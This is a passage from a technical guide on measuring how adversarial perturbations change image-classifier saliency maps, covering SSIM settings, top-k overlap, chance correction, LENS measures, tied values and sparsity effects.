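| Halved: (0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3) | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.996 |
| Raised by 0.2: (0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8) | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.994 |

With $L = 255$, the reversed window scores as the most similar of the three. The lowest score that any two maps between 0 and 1 can get with this setting is about 0.87, so this error would make every attack appear to leave the maps almost unchanged. To check for it, one can compute SSIM between an array of zeros and an array of ones, which gives about 0.0001 with $L = 1$ and about 0.87 with $L = 255$.

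Multiplying both maps and $L$ by the same number leaves SSIM unchanged, so only the size of the values relative to $L$ matters. For maps divided by their root mean square, a sensible choice is one fixed $L$ for all pairs in a study, roughly equal to the range that most of the scaled values cover.

### Library defaults

Software packages differ in the value range and window they use. The scikit-image documentation for *skimage.metrics* advises users always to specify the range. Otherwise the library estimates it from the data type, and for floating-point arrays it assumes values between −1 and 1, so $L = 2$. This is correct for signed maps on that scale, but for maps between 0 and 1 it is twice the correct value and makes both constants four times as large. As the table shows, the error barely affects windows with a strong signal. It matters more in faint ones.

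TorchMetrics, a library for the PyTorch machine learning framework, leaves the range unset by default, according to Lightning AI's *Structural Similarity Index Measure (SSIM)*. If software infers the range from each pair of maps, the constants vary between pairs and the scores are not strictly comparable. Kornia, another PyTorch library, assumes a range of 1 and requires the user to choose the window size.

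| Library | Default value range | Default window |
|---|---|---|
| scikit-image | estimated from the data type; 2 for floating-point arrays | 7 × 7, equal weights |
| TorchMetrics (Lightning AI) | unset | 11 × 11, Gaussian weights |
| Kornia (version 0.7.1) | 1 | Gaussian weights; no default size |

The following call in scikit-image reproduces the settings of Wang and colleagues for maps between 0 and 1:

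```python
structural_similarity(map_before, map_after, data_range=1.0,
                      gaussian_weights=True, sigma=1.5,
                      use_sample_covariance=False)
```

The last setting makes the library divide by the number of pixels in a window instead of one less than that number. For a 7 × 7 window, this changes every variance and covariance by about 2 per cent. The change cancels out of the formula except where the constants are important.

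Papers on saliency maps do not all use the same window. Adebayo and colleagues used scikit-image with a window 5 pixels wide. Dehghani and colleagues give the SSIM formula but not the window size or the values of the constants, so a reader cannot reproduce their scores from the description alone. A paper should report the library and its version, the value range, and the size and weighting of the window.

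### Faint, smooth and signed regions

Even with the right settings, SSIM scores can be hard to predict from looking at the maps. Nilsson and Akenine-Möller compared images that were each a single shade of grey. SSIM is almost 1 for a white image and one that is darker by 2/255, a difference that is hard to see, but only about 0.62 for a black image and one that is brighter by the same amount. If the second image is brighter than black by 26/255, a tenth of the full range, SSIM is about 0.01, so the remaining nine tenths of the range all produce scores close to zero.

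In a saliency map, black (0) means no importance. A uniform window that rises from 0 to 0.02 has an SSIM of 0.2, while one that falls from 1 to 0.8 has an SSIM of 0.98. A faint haze across the background can therefore lower SSIM far more than a 20% drop in importance in the brightest region. Users looking at the heatmap would probably not notice the haze or its effect on the score.

Strong edges have the opposite effect. In rendered images with similar noise on both sides of an object's outline, Nilsson and Akenine-Möller found very high SSIM in a broad band around the outline. The edge makes the variance within the window large, so the noise is small by comparison. Saliency maps that contain traces of the input image, as Integrated Gradients maps often do, may score high along object outlines for the same reason, even if the values around those outlines have changed.

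SSIM also depends on the scale of the pattern relative to the window. Nilsson and Akenine-Möller compared a gradual transition from black to white with its mirror image. At 16 × 16 pixels, the structure part was −0.90, as expected for opposite patterns. At 256 × 256 pixels, it was 0.86, because the transition is so gradual that the values hardly change within an 11-pixel window, and the constant outweighs the negative covariance.

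Enlarged Grad-CAM maps are just as smooth. Suppose importance rises by 0.2 from one cell of a 7 × 7 grid to the next, but falls by 0.2 after an attack. Enlarging the maps to 224 × 224 pixels spreads each step over 32 pixels. For windows with equal means, the standard Gaussian window then gives an SSIM of about 0.67. On the original grid, a 3 × 3 window with equal weights gives −0.97. Enlarging the maps can thus hide a complete reversal of the local pattern, so SSIM is worth computing on the original grid as well.

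At the other extreme, SSIM is sensitive to tiny displacements of very fine patterns. Two checkerboards of single black and white pixels, one the inverse of the other, have an SSIM of −0.9964, although both look like the same grey from a normal distance. Moving a checkerboard sideways by one pixel inverts it. A finely textured gradient map could likewise lose much of its SSIM if the texture shifted by a pixel, even if the map still highlighted the same object.

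With signed maps, SSIM can stay high even when every value changes sign, because the luminance and structure parts both become negative and their product is positive. With $L = 2$, the window (0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6) and its negative, (0, −0.2, −0.4, −0.6), have an SSIM of about 0.93. All the evidence for a class has become evidence against it, yet the score is close to 1, the value for identical maps. This may partly explain why Adebayo and colleagues found that SSIM between signed Integrated Gradients maps stayed high after randomisation had disrupted the signs.

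A fixed shift solves the problem by adding 1 to every value and dividing by 2, which moves both maps from [−1, 1] to [0, 1]. Unlike separate min-max scaling, this puts zero importance at the same value, 0.5, in both maps. The two windows become (0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8) and (0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2), and with $L = 1$ their SSIM is about −0.78. The score depends on the shift, so researchers should report which shift they used.

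Multi-scale SSIM, a variant that compares images at five resolutions, raises the structure term to fractional powers. When that term is negative, as it can be for maps with opposite patterns, the result is undefined, and most programming languages return "not a number". Dropping those pairs would remove some of the largest changes from a study.

### What the average leaves out

An SSIM of 0.5 can mean that every window scores 0.5, as in the example with one extreme pixel, or that half the windows score 1 and the other half 0. A map of the local scores distinguishes these cases. Kornia returns this map by default, and scikit-image returns it with `full=True`. If the scores are low nearly everywhere, a change in scale is a likely cause. If they are low in only one region, the attack has probably changed the map there.

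The average does not indicate where in the image the maps differ. If 5 per cent of the windows fall from 1 to 0, SSIM drops by 0.05, whether those windows cover a tumour or an empty corner of the scan. SSIM is also largely insensitive to how far a feature moves. If a small bright spot on an otherwise uniform background moves so far that no window contains both its old and new positions, moving it further does not change the score. A shift of 20 pixels, which might leave the spot on the same organ, can therefore give the same score as a shift of 120 pixels.

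The average also gives a window over the most salient part of the map the same weight as one over pixels with hardly any importance. Wang and colleagues mention that an application could give some regions more weight, but they used equal weights. For saliency maps, one could weight each window by its share of the total importance, averaged over both maps so that the old and new bright regions both count. Such a score is not comparable with published SSIM values, so it should accompany the plain average rather than replace it.

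## Computing peak overlap

Unlike SSIM, peak overlap uses only the most salient pixels. The term is a description rather than an established name, and four literature searches found no paper that applies it to saliency maps. Papers that compute similar measures call them top-k intersection, top-k overlap or top-k Jaccard. Their formulas differ, so a peak overlap of 0.5 is hard to interpret without the formula used.

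### Four definitions

Let $S$ be the set of the $k$ most salient pixels in the map from before the adversarial change, and $T$ the same for the map from after it. The commonest form of peak overlap is top-k overlap, the number of pixels in both sets divided by $k$:

$$o = \frac{|S \cap T|}{k}$$

Another form is intersection over union (IoU), also known as the Jaccard index, which divides the shared pixels by all the pixels that are in at least one of the sets. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar (2026), in *Feature Attribution Stability Suite*, report it alongside SSIM and a rank correlation, and *Rethinking Brain Decoding with CLIP* uses it too. Two sets of $k$ pixels that share $ok$ of them have $2k - ok$ pixels between them, so

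$$\text{IoU} = \frac{ok}{2k - ok} = \frac{o}{2 - o}$$

An overlap of 0.5 corresponds to an IoU of 0.33, and an overlap of 0.8 corresponds to an IoU of 0.67. This conversion works for a single pair of maps but not for an average over many pairs. If one pair has an overlap of 0 and another has an overlap of 1, the average overlap and the average IoU are both 0.5, but converting the average overlap would give an IoU of 0.33.

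One can also mark every pixel above a fixed fraction of the map's maximum, such as one half, and compute the IoU of the two marked regions. These regions can differ in size, so the IoU falls when a peak spreads. If a region grows from 100 to 400 pixels around the same spot, the IoU is 0.25, while top-k overlap with $k = 100$ may still be 1. However, the cut-off depends on a single pixel, the maximum.

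The simplest measure of peak overlap is the distance between the highest pixel in one map and the highest pixel in the other. It is easy to interpret but unstable. If a map has two peaks half an image width apart, with values of 1.00 and 0.99, a tiny change can swap their order and increase the distance from zero to half the image width.

For example, a row of ten pixels might have the values (0, 1, 3, 8, 10, 7, 2, 1, 0, 0), and an attack might raise only the last value from 0 to 30.

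| Form of peak overlap | Before | After | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k overlap, $k = 3$ | pixels 4, 5, 6 | pixels 4, 5, 10 | 0.67 |
| IoU of the top 3 | pixels 4, 5, 6 | pixels 4, 5, 10 | 0.50 |
| IoU of regions above half the maximum | pixels 4, 5, 6 | pixel 10 | 0 |
| Distance between the highest pixels | pixel 5 | pixel 10 | 5 pixels |

The same pair of maps scores anywhere from 0.67 to 0, and nine of its ten values have not changed.

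The form of peak overlap can also change which attribution method looks best. *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* (2026) compares saliency maps with outlines of the objects in the photographs. Its proposed method does best on a pointing test, which checks whether the highest pixel lies on the object. Score-CAM, a relative of Grad-CAM, has the highest IoU between the marked region and the whole object, because its smooth maps tend to cover objects broadly.

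Ghorbani and colleagues introduced top-k overlap to attack studies, reasoning that in many settings only the most important features are of interest. An early workshop version of their paper defines the measure as a count of shared pixels. Later work divides the count by $k$, so a figure in the older literature may be either a count or a share. Ghorbani and colleagues used $k = 1{,}000$ for ImageNet photographs and $k = 100$ for the much smaller images of CIFAR-10. One of their attacks lowers the relative importance of the pixels in $S$, which is nearly the same as minimising top-k overlap directly. A low overlap after that attack shows that it succeeded, but other measures are needed to tell how much else in the map has changed.

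Ghorbani and colleagues also measured how far a map's centre of mass (the average position of all pixels, weighted by importance) moves. Of their three measures, this one agreed best with how much the maps seemed to change to a human viewer. It too can miss changes, since two bright patches on opposite sides of the image can move apart symmetrically without moving the centre of mass.

### The score of unrelated maps

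Two unrelated maps still share some top pixels by chance. If the top $k$ pixels of each map lie at random among $N$ pixels, each pixel in $S$ has a probability of $k/N$ of also being in $T$. The two sets share $k \times k/N$ pixels on average, so the expected overlap is $k/N$.

For $k = 1{,}000$ in a map of 224 × 224 = 50,176 pixels, the chance level is 2 per cent, or about 20 pixels. The standard deviation is about 4 pixels, so even 40 shared pixels would be very unlikely by chance. For $k = 100$ in a CIFAR-10 image of 32 × 32 pixels, the chance level is almost 10 per cent. An overlap of 0.3 is therefore 15 times the chance level in the larger map but only three times in the CIFAR-10 map.

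To put such scores on a common footing, one can subtract the chance level $c$ and rescale:

$$o_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{o - c}{1 - c}$$

The corrected score is 0 when the overlap equals the chance level and 1 when the two sets are identical. An overlap of 0.4 becomes 0.39 if the chance level is 2 per cent, but 0.2 if it is 25 per cent.

In practice $k/N$ is often too low as an estimate of chance overlap, because the top pixels of real maps are not randomly placed. Handwritten digits are an extreme case, because Integrated Gradients with a black baseline always gives the black background a score of zero, so only about 157 of the 784 pixels can be salient. For two maps of the same digit, sets of 100 top pixels drawn at random from those 157 would overlap by 64 per cent on average, while $k/N$ is only 13 per cent.

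*Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models* (2026) makes the same point about heart ultrasound, where it measures the overlap between saliency maps and an outline of the ventricle. Maps from a convolutional network follow a coarse grid of feature maps, and maps from a transformer follow a different grid, even when the maps carry no information about the particular scan. The score of a random map processed the same way therefore differs from the fraction of the area that the ventricle covers, and the difference varies between networks and between patient groups. The paper concludes that researchers must measure the chance level instead of calculating it.

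The baseline for peak overlap between maps from before and after an attack is the unrelated-map reference, which is the average overlap between maps of different photographs made with the same network, attribution method and settings. This reference is likely to be well above $k/N$ because photographers tend to put their subject in the middle.

The spread of the reference overlap matters as well as its average. In a Grad-CAM map with 7 × 7 cells, the top 1,000 pixels of the enlarged map cover roughly one cell. If the brightest cell lies at random, about one in 49 pairs of unrelated maps will have an overlap close to 1, and most of the others will have an overlap close to 0. The average is still about 2 per cent, but a high overlap in a single pair is much weaker evidence that the maps are related than it would be for finely scattered gradient maps.

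An overlap score above chance does not measure how much one model's reasoning differs from another's. In the ultrasound study, two networks' overlaps with the ventricle differed by 18 per cent, but the share of the prediction that depended on the ventricle differed threefold.

### Small shifts

Top-k overlap counts a pixel only if it is among the k most salient pixels in both maps. Suppose the 100 most salient pixels form a 10 × 10 square, and this square moves five pixels sideways. Five of its ten columns still cover the old position, so the overlap is 0.5 and the IoU is 0.33. If the square also moves five pixels down, the overlap is 0.25.

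A shift of five pixels is about 2 per cent of the width of a 224-pixel image, and few people would notice it on a heatmap. Once the square has moved ten pixels or more, the overlap is zero, so the score is the same whether the peak has moved to the next rib or to the opposite lung.

A small shift reduces peak overlap more when the bright features are narrow. A line one pixel wide loses all its overlap when it moves sideways by one pixel. A block of 32 × 32 pixels, the size of one cell in an enlarged Grad-CAM map, keeps 84 per cent after moving sideways by five pixels. Gradient maps, which have narrower features, can therefore score lower than Grad-CAM maps even if the evidence in both has moved the same distance.

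Kamath, Mittal and colleagues (2024) argue in *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions* that top-k overlap penalises shifts of one or two pixels so heavily that random noise looks like a strong attack. Ghorbani and colleagues had already found low overlaps after adding random noise. In several attacked flower photographs, Kamath and colleagues found overlaps between 0.04 and 0.45, although the bright pixels had stayed on the flower. Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, repeat the concern that top-k overlap and rank correlations may penalise changes unfairly, and list both as measures still in use.

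### Allowing for neighbouring pixels

As a replacement, Kamath and colleagues propose a family of measures called LENS, short for "locality-sensitive". Let $N_w(T)$ be the set of all pixels that lie within $w$ rows and $w$ columns of some pixel in $T$, so that each pixel in $T$ has a window of $(2w+1) \times (2w+1)$ pixels around it. The two basic measures are

$$w\text{-LENS-prec@}k = \frac{|S \cap N_w(T)|}{k}, \qquad w\text{-LENS-recall@}k = \frac{|N_w(S) \cap T|}{k}$$

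LENS precision is the share of the old top pixels that have a new top pixel nearby. LENS recall is the share of the new top pixels that have an old one nearby. With $w = 0$, both equal top-k overlap, and neither can fall as $w$ grows. For the 10 × 10 square that moves five pixels sideways, both are 0.6 with $w = 1$, 0.7 with $w = 2$ and 1 with $w = 5$.

Kamath and colleagues also object that the top pixels often cluster in one small region even when the image has several important parts, which makes them easier to attack. They propose selecting diverse pixels by taking the most salient pixel, excluding the window around it, taking the most salient remaining pixel, and repeating until there are $k$. One then computes top-k overlap or the LENS measures on these spread-out sets.

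This procedure does not always find the separated set with the highest total importance, although they state that it does. In a row of pixels with values (2, 3, 2, 0, 0), with $k = 2$ and $w = 1$, the procedure takes the 3, has to skip both 2s, and ends with a total of 3. The two 2s are far enough apart to be selected together and add up to 4. This does little harm to the comparison because the same rule applies to both maps.

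The replacements raise the scores enormously. For one attacked flower photograph with $k = 1{,}000$, Kamath and colleagues report the following values:

| Measure | All top pixels | Diverse pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k overlap | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| 1-LENS-recall | 0.25 | 0.87 |
| 1-LENS-prec | 0.37 | 0.86 |
| 2-LENS-recall | 0.40 | 0.95 |
| 2-LENS-prec | 0.62 | 0.93 |

Averages over whole datasets show the same tendency. On handwritten digits and small pictures of clothing, top-k overlap after an attack was near 0.4, while 1-LENS-prec was above 0.9. On ImageNet, randomly changing every pixel value up or down by a small amount gave an average top-k overlap of 0.26 between the Integrated Gradients maps of a ResNet-50 before and after the change. The average 3-LENS-recall was 0.71, and its diverse version averaged 0.84.

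### What the LENS measures may overlook

Part of this rise comes from a higher chance level. With $w = 3$, each top pixel has a window of 49 pixels. A thousand scattered pixels then have windows with up to 49,000 pixels in total, nearly the size of a 224 × 224 map, so almost any pixel has a good chance of being "nearby". If the top pixels lie at random, the probability that a given window contains at least one of them is about

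$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{k}{N}\right)^{(2w+1)^2}$$

The table applies this formula to four of the image types that Kamath and colleagues used, with their values of $k$. The calculation ignores the edges of the image.

| Image | $k$ | Top-k overlap by chance | 1-LENS | 2-LENS | 3-LENS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photograph, 224 × 224 | 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| Flower photograph, 128 × 128 | 1,000 | 0.06 | 0.43 | 0.79 | 0.95 |
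| Traffic sign, 32 × 32 | 100 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Handwritten digit, 28 × 28 | 100 | 0.13 | 0.71 | 0.97 | above 0.99 |

On this assumption, most of the improvement on ImageNet disappears. After correcting for chance, the Integrated Gradients scores are 0.25 for top-k overlap and 0.24 for 3-LENS-recall. The improvement on the digits remains, since 0.9 is well above 0.71, whereas 0.4 is not far above 0.13.

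The top pixels of real maps usually cluster, which makes their windows overlap and lowers the chance level. This is presumably why the attacked flower photograph had a 2-LENS-recall of 0.40, far below the 0.79 for random pixels. Diverse pixels cannot cluster, and they cover more of the image than random pixels do. Their chance level is therefore probably above 0.79, and the 0.95 that looked like near-perfect agreement may be only slightly better than the score of two unrelated maps. Anyone who uses a LENS measure should compute the score of unrelated maps on that same measure for reference.

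LENS precision can also be misleadingly high, because one new pixel can count as the neighbour of many old ones. Suppose the top 49 pixels form a 7 × 7 square, and an attack leaves the centre pixel in place but moves the other 48 to a distant corner. The overlap is 1/49, or 0.02, yet 3-LENS-prec is 1, because all 49 old pixels lie within three pixels of the one that remains. LENS recall is 0.02, which reflects the change. Researchers should report both LENS precision and recall, or the lower of the two.

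Diverse selection can choose many pixels outside the peak. A 7 × 7 window keeps the chosen pixels at least four rows or columns apart, so a thousand of them need about 16,000 pixels, or about a third of a 224 × 224 map. If the important region is a small tumour, most of the chosen pixels will lie in the background, so the score will mainly compare the backgrounds of the two maps.

A three-pixel shift is negligible in a photograph of a dog, but in a scan it can move a peak from a vessel wall to the tissue beside it. The choice of $w$ should depend on how large a shift would be harmless to the person using the map, and that distance has to be chosen before anyone sees the scores.

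To support their measures, Kamath and colleagues showed people a flower photograph with its original map and an altered one, without saying which was which. The researchers count 70 per cent of the answers as agreeing with 3-LENS-prec and 30 per cent as agreeing with top-k overlap. But the 70 per cent include people who found the maps dissimilar but thought both seemed to fit the image, and people who preferred the altered map. The survey therefore shows that many people accept either map as an explanation, not that they find the two maps alike.

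The high scores may also reflect the lack of a good attack. Kamath and colleagues tried to build one that minimises 1-LENS-prec, but it was weaker than the original attack, even when measured by 1-LENS-prec. They suggest that attacking such measures may take fundamentally different ideas. Until such an attack is found, a high LENS score shows resistance to attacks designed to target other measures.

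LENS is therefore a useful addition to top-k overlap. If top-k overlap is low but both LENS measures are far above their references, the peaks have probably moved only slightly. If all three measures are near their references, the peaks have moved farther away.

### Choosing k

Studies use very different values of $k$. Williamson and colleagues took the top 5 per cent of pixels, and Rabbi and colleagues took the top 20 per cent. Ghorbani and colleagues took the top 1,000 pixels, which is 2 per cent of an ImageNet photograph but 6 per cent of a flower photograph. Scores at different values of $k$ are not comparable, because larger sets share more pixels by chance.

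*Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training* (2024) compares gradient maps for photographs of birds with records of where people looked. The overlap was 33 per cent for the top 5 per cent of pixels and 42 per cent for the top 10 per cent. After the correction for chance, the figures are 30 and 35 per cent, so about a third of the rise comes from the larger $k$ alone. The overlap falls from nearly seven times the chance level for the top 5 per cent to about four times for the top 10 per cent.

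The most systematic test of $k$ is in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues, 2026). The Rashomon effect is the existence of many models that perform a task equally well but may do so in different ways. Apicella and colleagues trained groups of 100 networks that differed only in random factors, such as the initial weights or the order of the training data. For pairs of networks that predicted the same class for the same input, they compared saliency maps from four attribution methods, using the top 5, 10, 20 and 25 per cent of features.

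The overlap varied with $k$, but the ranking of the random factors stayed broadly the same. Different initial weights generally led to lower overlap than different data orders did. Where the ranking changed, the scores were close together. This supports using overlap to rank conditions, but not judging them by a fixed cut-off such as "an overlap below 0.5", which would give different results at $k$ = 5 and 25 per cent.

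Chance overlap averages about 10 per cent, whether the top 10 per cent is about 307 of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 map or a handful of features in a small table of data. High overlaps by chance are more common with few features. Two random pairs out of 21 features share at least one feature 19 per cent of the time, which gives an overlap of 0.5 or more. With the CIFAR-10 map, an overlap of 0.5 by chance is practically impossible. These figures contradict Apicella and colleagues' suggestion that accidental agreement is likelier with the 307 values than with the handful of features.

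Their result concerns retrained networks and may not hold under attack. For example, one attack might leave the 500 brightest pixels alone but replace the next 2,000, and another might keep the same 2,500 pixels on top but shuffle their order at random. At $k = 500$, the overlap is 1 for the first attack and about 0.2 for the second. At $k = 2{,}500$, these values are reversed. An attack that targets the top $k$ pixels may also do the most damage at that $k$, so measuring overlap at other values is useful too. In tests on digits, Kamath and colleagues built the attack for 200 pixels and evaluated it on the top 100.

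A sensible approach is to fix a main value of $k$ in advance, as a share of the pixels, and to base it on the size of the region a user would act on. A tumour of 40 × 40 pixels covers about 3 per cent of a 224 × 224 scan, so overlap between the top 25 per cent of pixels would mostly measure the tumour's surroundings. Reporting the overlap at several other values, each with its own unrelated-map reference, shows whether the conclusion depends on the choice of $k$.

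### Ties

Top-$k$ overlap assumes that every map has a unique set of $k$ highest pixels. A map with only 300 non-zero pixels has no unique top 1,000, and sorting software fills the other 700 places with zero-valued pixels, often chosen by their position in the array.

Suppose the maps from before and after an attack each have 300 non-zero pixels near the centre, with none in common. If the software takes zeros from the top left corner onwards, both sets will contain the same 700 background pixels, and the overlap will be 0.70. Breaking the ties at random, separately for each map, would give an overlap of about 0.02.

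Random tie-breaking has the opposite problem when the maps are identical. It selects different zeros in each map, so the overlap is little more than 0.3 instead of 1. A better option is to use one value of $k$ for the whole study, low enough that every map has at least $k$ non-zero pixels. If that would make $k$ too small, one can separately report the IoU of the two sets of non-zero pixels.

The following function computes top-k overlap for maps with absolute or positive values. It stops with an error if either map has too few positive pixels.

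```python
import numpy as np

def top_k_overlap(map_before, map_after, k):
    a, b = map_before.ravel(), map_after.ravel()
    if min((a > 0).sum(), (b > 0).sum()) < k:
        raise ValueError("a map has fewer than k positive pixels")
    top_a = set(np.argsort(-a, kind="stable")[:k])
    top_b = set(np.argsort(-b, kind="stable")[:k])
    return len(top_a & top_b) / k
```

Ties also occur among positive values, and the function breaks those by position too. Clipping can cause them, and so can saving a map as an 8-bit image, which leaves only 256 possible values for 50,176 pixels, an average of 196 pixels per value. Enlarging a 7 × 7 Grad-CAM map by copying each cell produces blocks of 1,024 equal pixels, so the top 1,000 would be an arbitrary part of a single block. Computing the overlap on the raw, unclipped values at the original resolution avoids all three problems. To check for remaining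 ties, one can count how many pixels have the same value as the last one in the top $k$.

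## How sparse maps distort both scores

Large areas of zeros distort SSIM as well as rankings. In a sparse map, a few pixels hold nearly all the importance and most windows are empty. Windows that are empty in both maps score 1 and count fully in the average, so two sparse maps can have a high SSIM even if they highlight entirely different places.

### Two blocks that never meet

For example, two maps of 100 × 100 pixels might each be zero except for one 10 × 10 block of ones, with the two blocks far apart and away from the edges. A 7 × 7 SSIM window has 94 × 94 = 8,836 possible positions and overlaps each block at 16 × 16 = 256 of them, so only 512 windows overlap either block. The other 8,324 are empty in both maps and score 1.

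The 512 windows score almost nothing. A window inside a block compares all ones with all zeros, for which *Understanding SSIM* gives a score of 0.0001. Even a window that contains only one corner pixel of a block scores just 0.008. The average is therefore

$$\text{SSIM} \approx \frac{8{,}324 \times 1 + 512 \times 0}{8{,}836} \approx 0.94$$

The top-100 overlap is 0, and the average SSIM of the 512 windows that touch a block is almost 0. The overall SSIM of 0.94 reflects only how much of the two maps is empty, as other block sizes show.

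| Width of each block | Share of the map it covers | SSIM | Overlap of the blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 pixels | 0.25% | 0.97 | 0 |
| 10 pixels | 1% | 0.94 | 0 |
| 20 pixels | 4% | 0.85 | 0 |
| 30 pixels | 9% | 0.71 | 0 |
| 40 pixels | 16% | 0.52 | 0 |

For any pair of maps, let $e$ be the share of windows that are empty in both and $s$ the average SSIM of the remaining windows. Then

$$\text{SSIM} = e + (1 - e)\,s, \qquad\text{so}\qquad s = \frac{\text{SSIM} - e}{1 - e}$$

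Anyone who knows $e$ can work out $s$ from a published SSIM, but papers rarely report it.

The same effect occurs in other mostly dark images. Li and Armour (2022), in *Intensity-Sensitive Similarity Indexes for Image Quality Assessment*, compared two reconstructions of a simulated radio sky, made at different noise levels. They wanted to know how much the radio sources differed, but SSIM was 0.9707 because the empty sky was alike in both. *CSIM* (2024), which proposes an alternative to SSIM, describes SSIM's failure to detect small changes on a broad uniform background as a well-known limitation.

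The stabilising constants also push the SSIM of very faint windows towards 1, so the background does not have to be exactly zero to inflate the score. Ashesh, Deschamps and Jug (2024) call this saturation in *MicroSSIM*. When they compared images with pure random noise, which should give a score near 0, a microscope image scored much higher than an ordinary photograph. For saliency maps scaled to between 0 and 1, two unrelated patches of noise with equal means have an SSIM of about 0.95 if their standard deviation is 0.005, but about 0.04 if it is 0.1.

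Preparing each image separately can make this worse. When Ashesh and colleagues subtracted a background level estimated separately for each noise image, their version of SSIM averaged 0.61 between microscope images and noise. With one background level for the whole dataset, it averaged −0.17. The separate estimates centred both backgrounds on zero, which made them look alike. This is another reason to put both saliency maps on a shared scale.

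### Skin-lesion maps with fewer and fewer cells

Dehghani and colleagues measured how SSIM changes as a map gets sparser. They trained a small network to classify photographs of skin lesions, then used class activation mapping (CAM), the forerunner of Grad-CAM, to compute a map of 7 × 7 cells for each of 2,004 test images. They also simplified the maps, for instance by keeping only the highest cells and setting the others to zero, which gave 67 settings in all. For each setting, they compared every image's map with the maps of three mildly altered copies, each with a small random crop and some added noise. These changes are not adversarial, and the researchers did not check that the predicted class stayed the same.

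They also measured faithfulness, or how well a map marks the pixels that affect the output. They blurred the patches that the map ranks highest and recorded how far the class score fell, then started from a blurred image and restored the same patches first. The composite score combines three such measures, each scaled between the worst and the best of the 67 settings, so it is meaningful only for comparing those settings.

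| Map | Mean SSIM | Composite faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Full map, 49 cells | 0.82 | 0.94 |
| Highest 46% of cells kept (22 cells) | 0.66 | 0.92 |
| Highest 4% of cells kept (1 cell) | 0.94 | 0.45 |
| Whole map reduced to a single cell | 1.00 | 0.05 |

The last row shows a blank map. Reducing the grid to 1 × 1 and enlarging it again gives every pixel the same value, and min-max scaling then sets them all to zero. Two blank maps have an SSIM of 1, whichever images they come from. A blank map provides no ranking of patches, so its faithfulness of 0.05 comes from an arbitrary order.

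Dehghani and colleagues shortlisted settings that no other setting beat on faithfulness, SSIM and amount of computation together, and the shortlist for each of three scenarios still included a nearly blank map, reduced to one cell. They point out that being shortlisted doesn't show that such a map is good, and that SSIM needs to be read together with faithfulness. They chose the full map for all three scenarios, along with a simplified version in two of them.

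The map with one cell kept is more informative, because its only content is the position of that cell. After scaling, the cell always has the value 1, so two such maps are either identical or have their bright cell in different places. With the standard 11 × 11 window, if the cell moved to a distant part of the image, SSIM would still be about 0.92 if the software enlarges the map by copying cells, and about 0.83 if it interpolates. The average of 0.94 therefore suggests that the brightest cell moved in at least about a third of the comparisons, so top-1 overlap in that setting would be no more than about two thirds. This estimate is rough, because the actual window and method of enlargement are unknown.

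### Why SSIM falls before it rises

SSIM drops from 0.82 to 0.66 when about half the cells are removed, then climbs to 0.94 when only one is left. Empty windows alone can't account for the dip, because they would make SSIM rise steadily as cells disappear. Dehghani and colleagues do not explain it, but the hard cut-off is a likely cause.

In the full map, a slight change in a cell's value has a slight effect. If only the top 22 cells are kept, a cell that slips from 22nd to 23rd place drops from a middling value to zero, and the cell that replaces it jumps from zero to a middling value. Every window that touches either cell then scores low. If each map keeps $K$ of 49 cells, at most $2 \times \min(K, 49 - K)$ cells can switch in this way, which is none for the full map, 44 for $K = 22$ and only two for $K = 1$. The area that is empty in both maps is still fairly small near the middle of the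 range, but it covers almost the whole map when only one cell is kept.

A low SSIM does not necessarily mean a worse map either. With 22 cells, SSIM was only 0.66, yet blurring the highest-ranked patches lowered the class score more than it did under any of the other 66 settings.

With other simplifications, SSIM rises without the dip. Dehghani and colleagues also made the maps black and white by setting every cell above a threshold to 1 and every other cell to 0. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 of the maximum increased SSIM from 0.83 to 0.93 and lowered composite faithfulness from 0.78 to 0.51.

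### Measuring sparsity

A reader can allow for sparsity only if the paper reports it. Gomez, Fréour and Mouchère (2022), in *Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods*, measure sparsity by dividing the maximum of a min-max scaled map by its mean. On photographs of birds, this ratio averaged 5.28 for Grad-CAM on a ResNet-50, and the averages across all the methods and networks they tested ranged from 2.18 to 16.02. Each map in the two-block example has a ratio of 100. *Explaining What Machines See* (2025), a survey of explanation methods for object detection, uses the same ratio.

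The ratio is easy to compute, but it depends on a single pixel. In a 224 × 224 map with values spread evenly from 0 to 1, the ratio is 2. Raising one pixel to 20 increases the ratio to about 40, although the other 50,175 pixels are unchanged.

The Gini index, which economists use to measure inequality of income, is much less sensitive to outliers. Hurley and Rickard (2008), in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, define it for $N$ values sorted from smallest to largest, $c_{(1)} \le \dots \le c_{(N)}$, as

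$$G = 1 - 2\sum_{k=1}^{N} \frac{c_{(k)}}{\sum_j c_{(j)}} \cdot \frac{N - k + \tfrac{1}{2}}{N}$$

For signed maps, the index is computed from absolute values. It is 0 if all pixels are equally important and close to 1 if one pixel has all the importance. For the four values (0, 0, 0, 1), it is $1 - 2 \times \tfrac{0.5}{4} = 0.75$. Each two-block map has an index of 0.99. In the map with the outlier, the index stays at 0.33.

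Hurley and Rickard compared 15 measures of sparsity against six criteria, and only the Gini index met them all. Several of the criteria are useful for saliency maps. Multiplying every value by the same number leaves the index unchanged, and so does enlarging a Grad-CAM map by copying each cell the same number of times. Adding the same amount to every pixel lowers the index, so a faint uniform haze makes a map less sparse. *H-Sets* (2026), for example, looks for groups of pixels that jointly influence a classifier and uses the index on saliency maps.

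However, SSIM depends on where the important pixels are, and the Gini index does not. Suppose the 100 ones in each map are spread over a regular grid, ten pixels apart, instead of forming a block, and the second map's grid is offset from the first by five pixels in both directions. The Gini index is still 0.99 and the overlap is still 0. But single pixels spread over the map fall within far more windows than a compact block does, so only about 18 per cent of the windows are empty in both maps, and SSIM is about 0.18 instead of 0.94. The share of empty windows is therefore better to report alongside SSIM than the Gini index, which is more useful for describing the maps themselves.

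### Comparing models whose maps differ in sparsity

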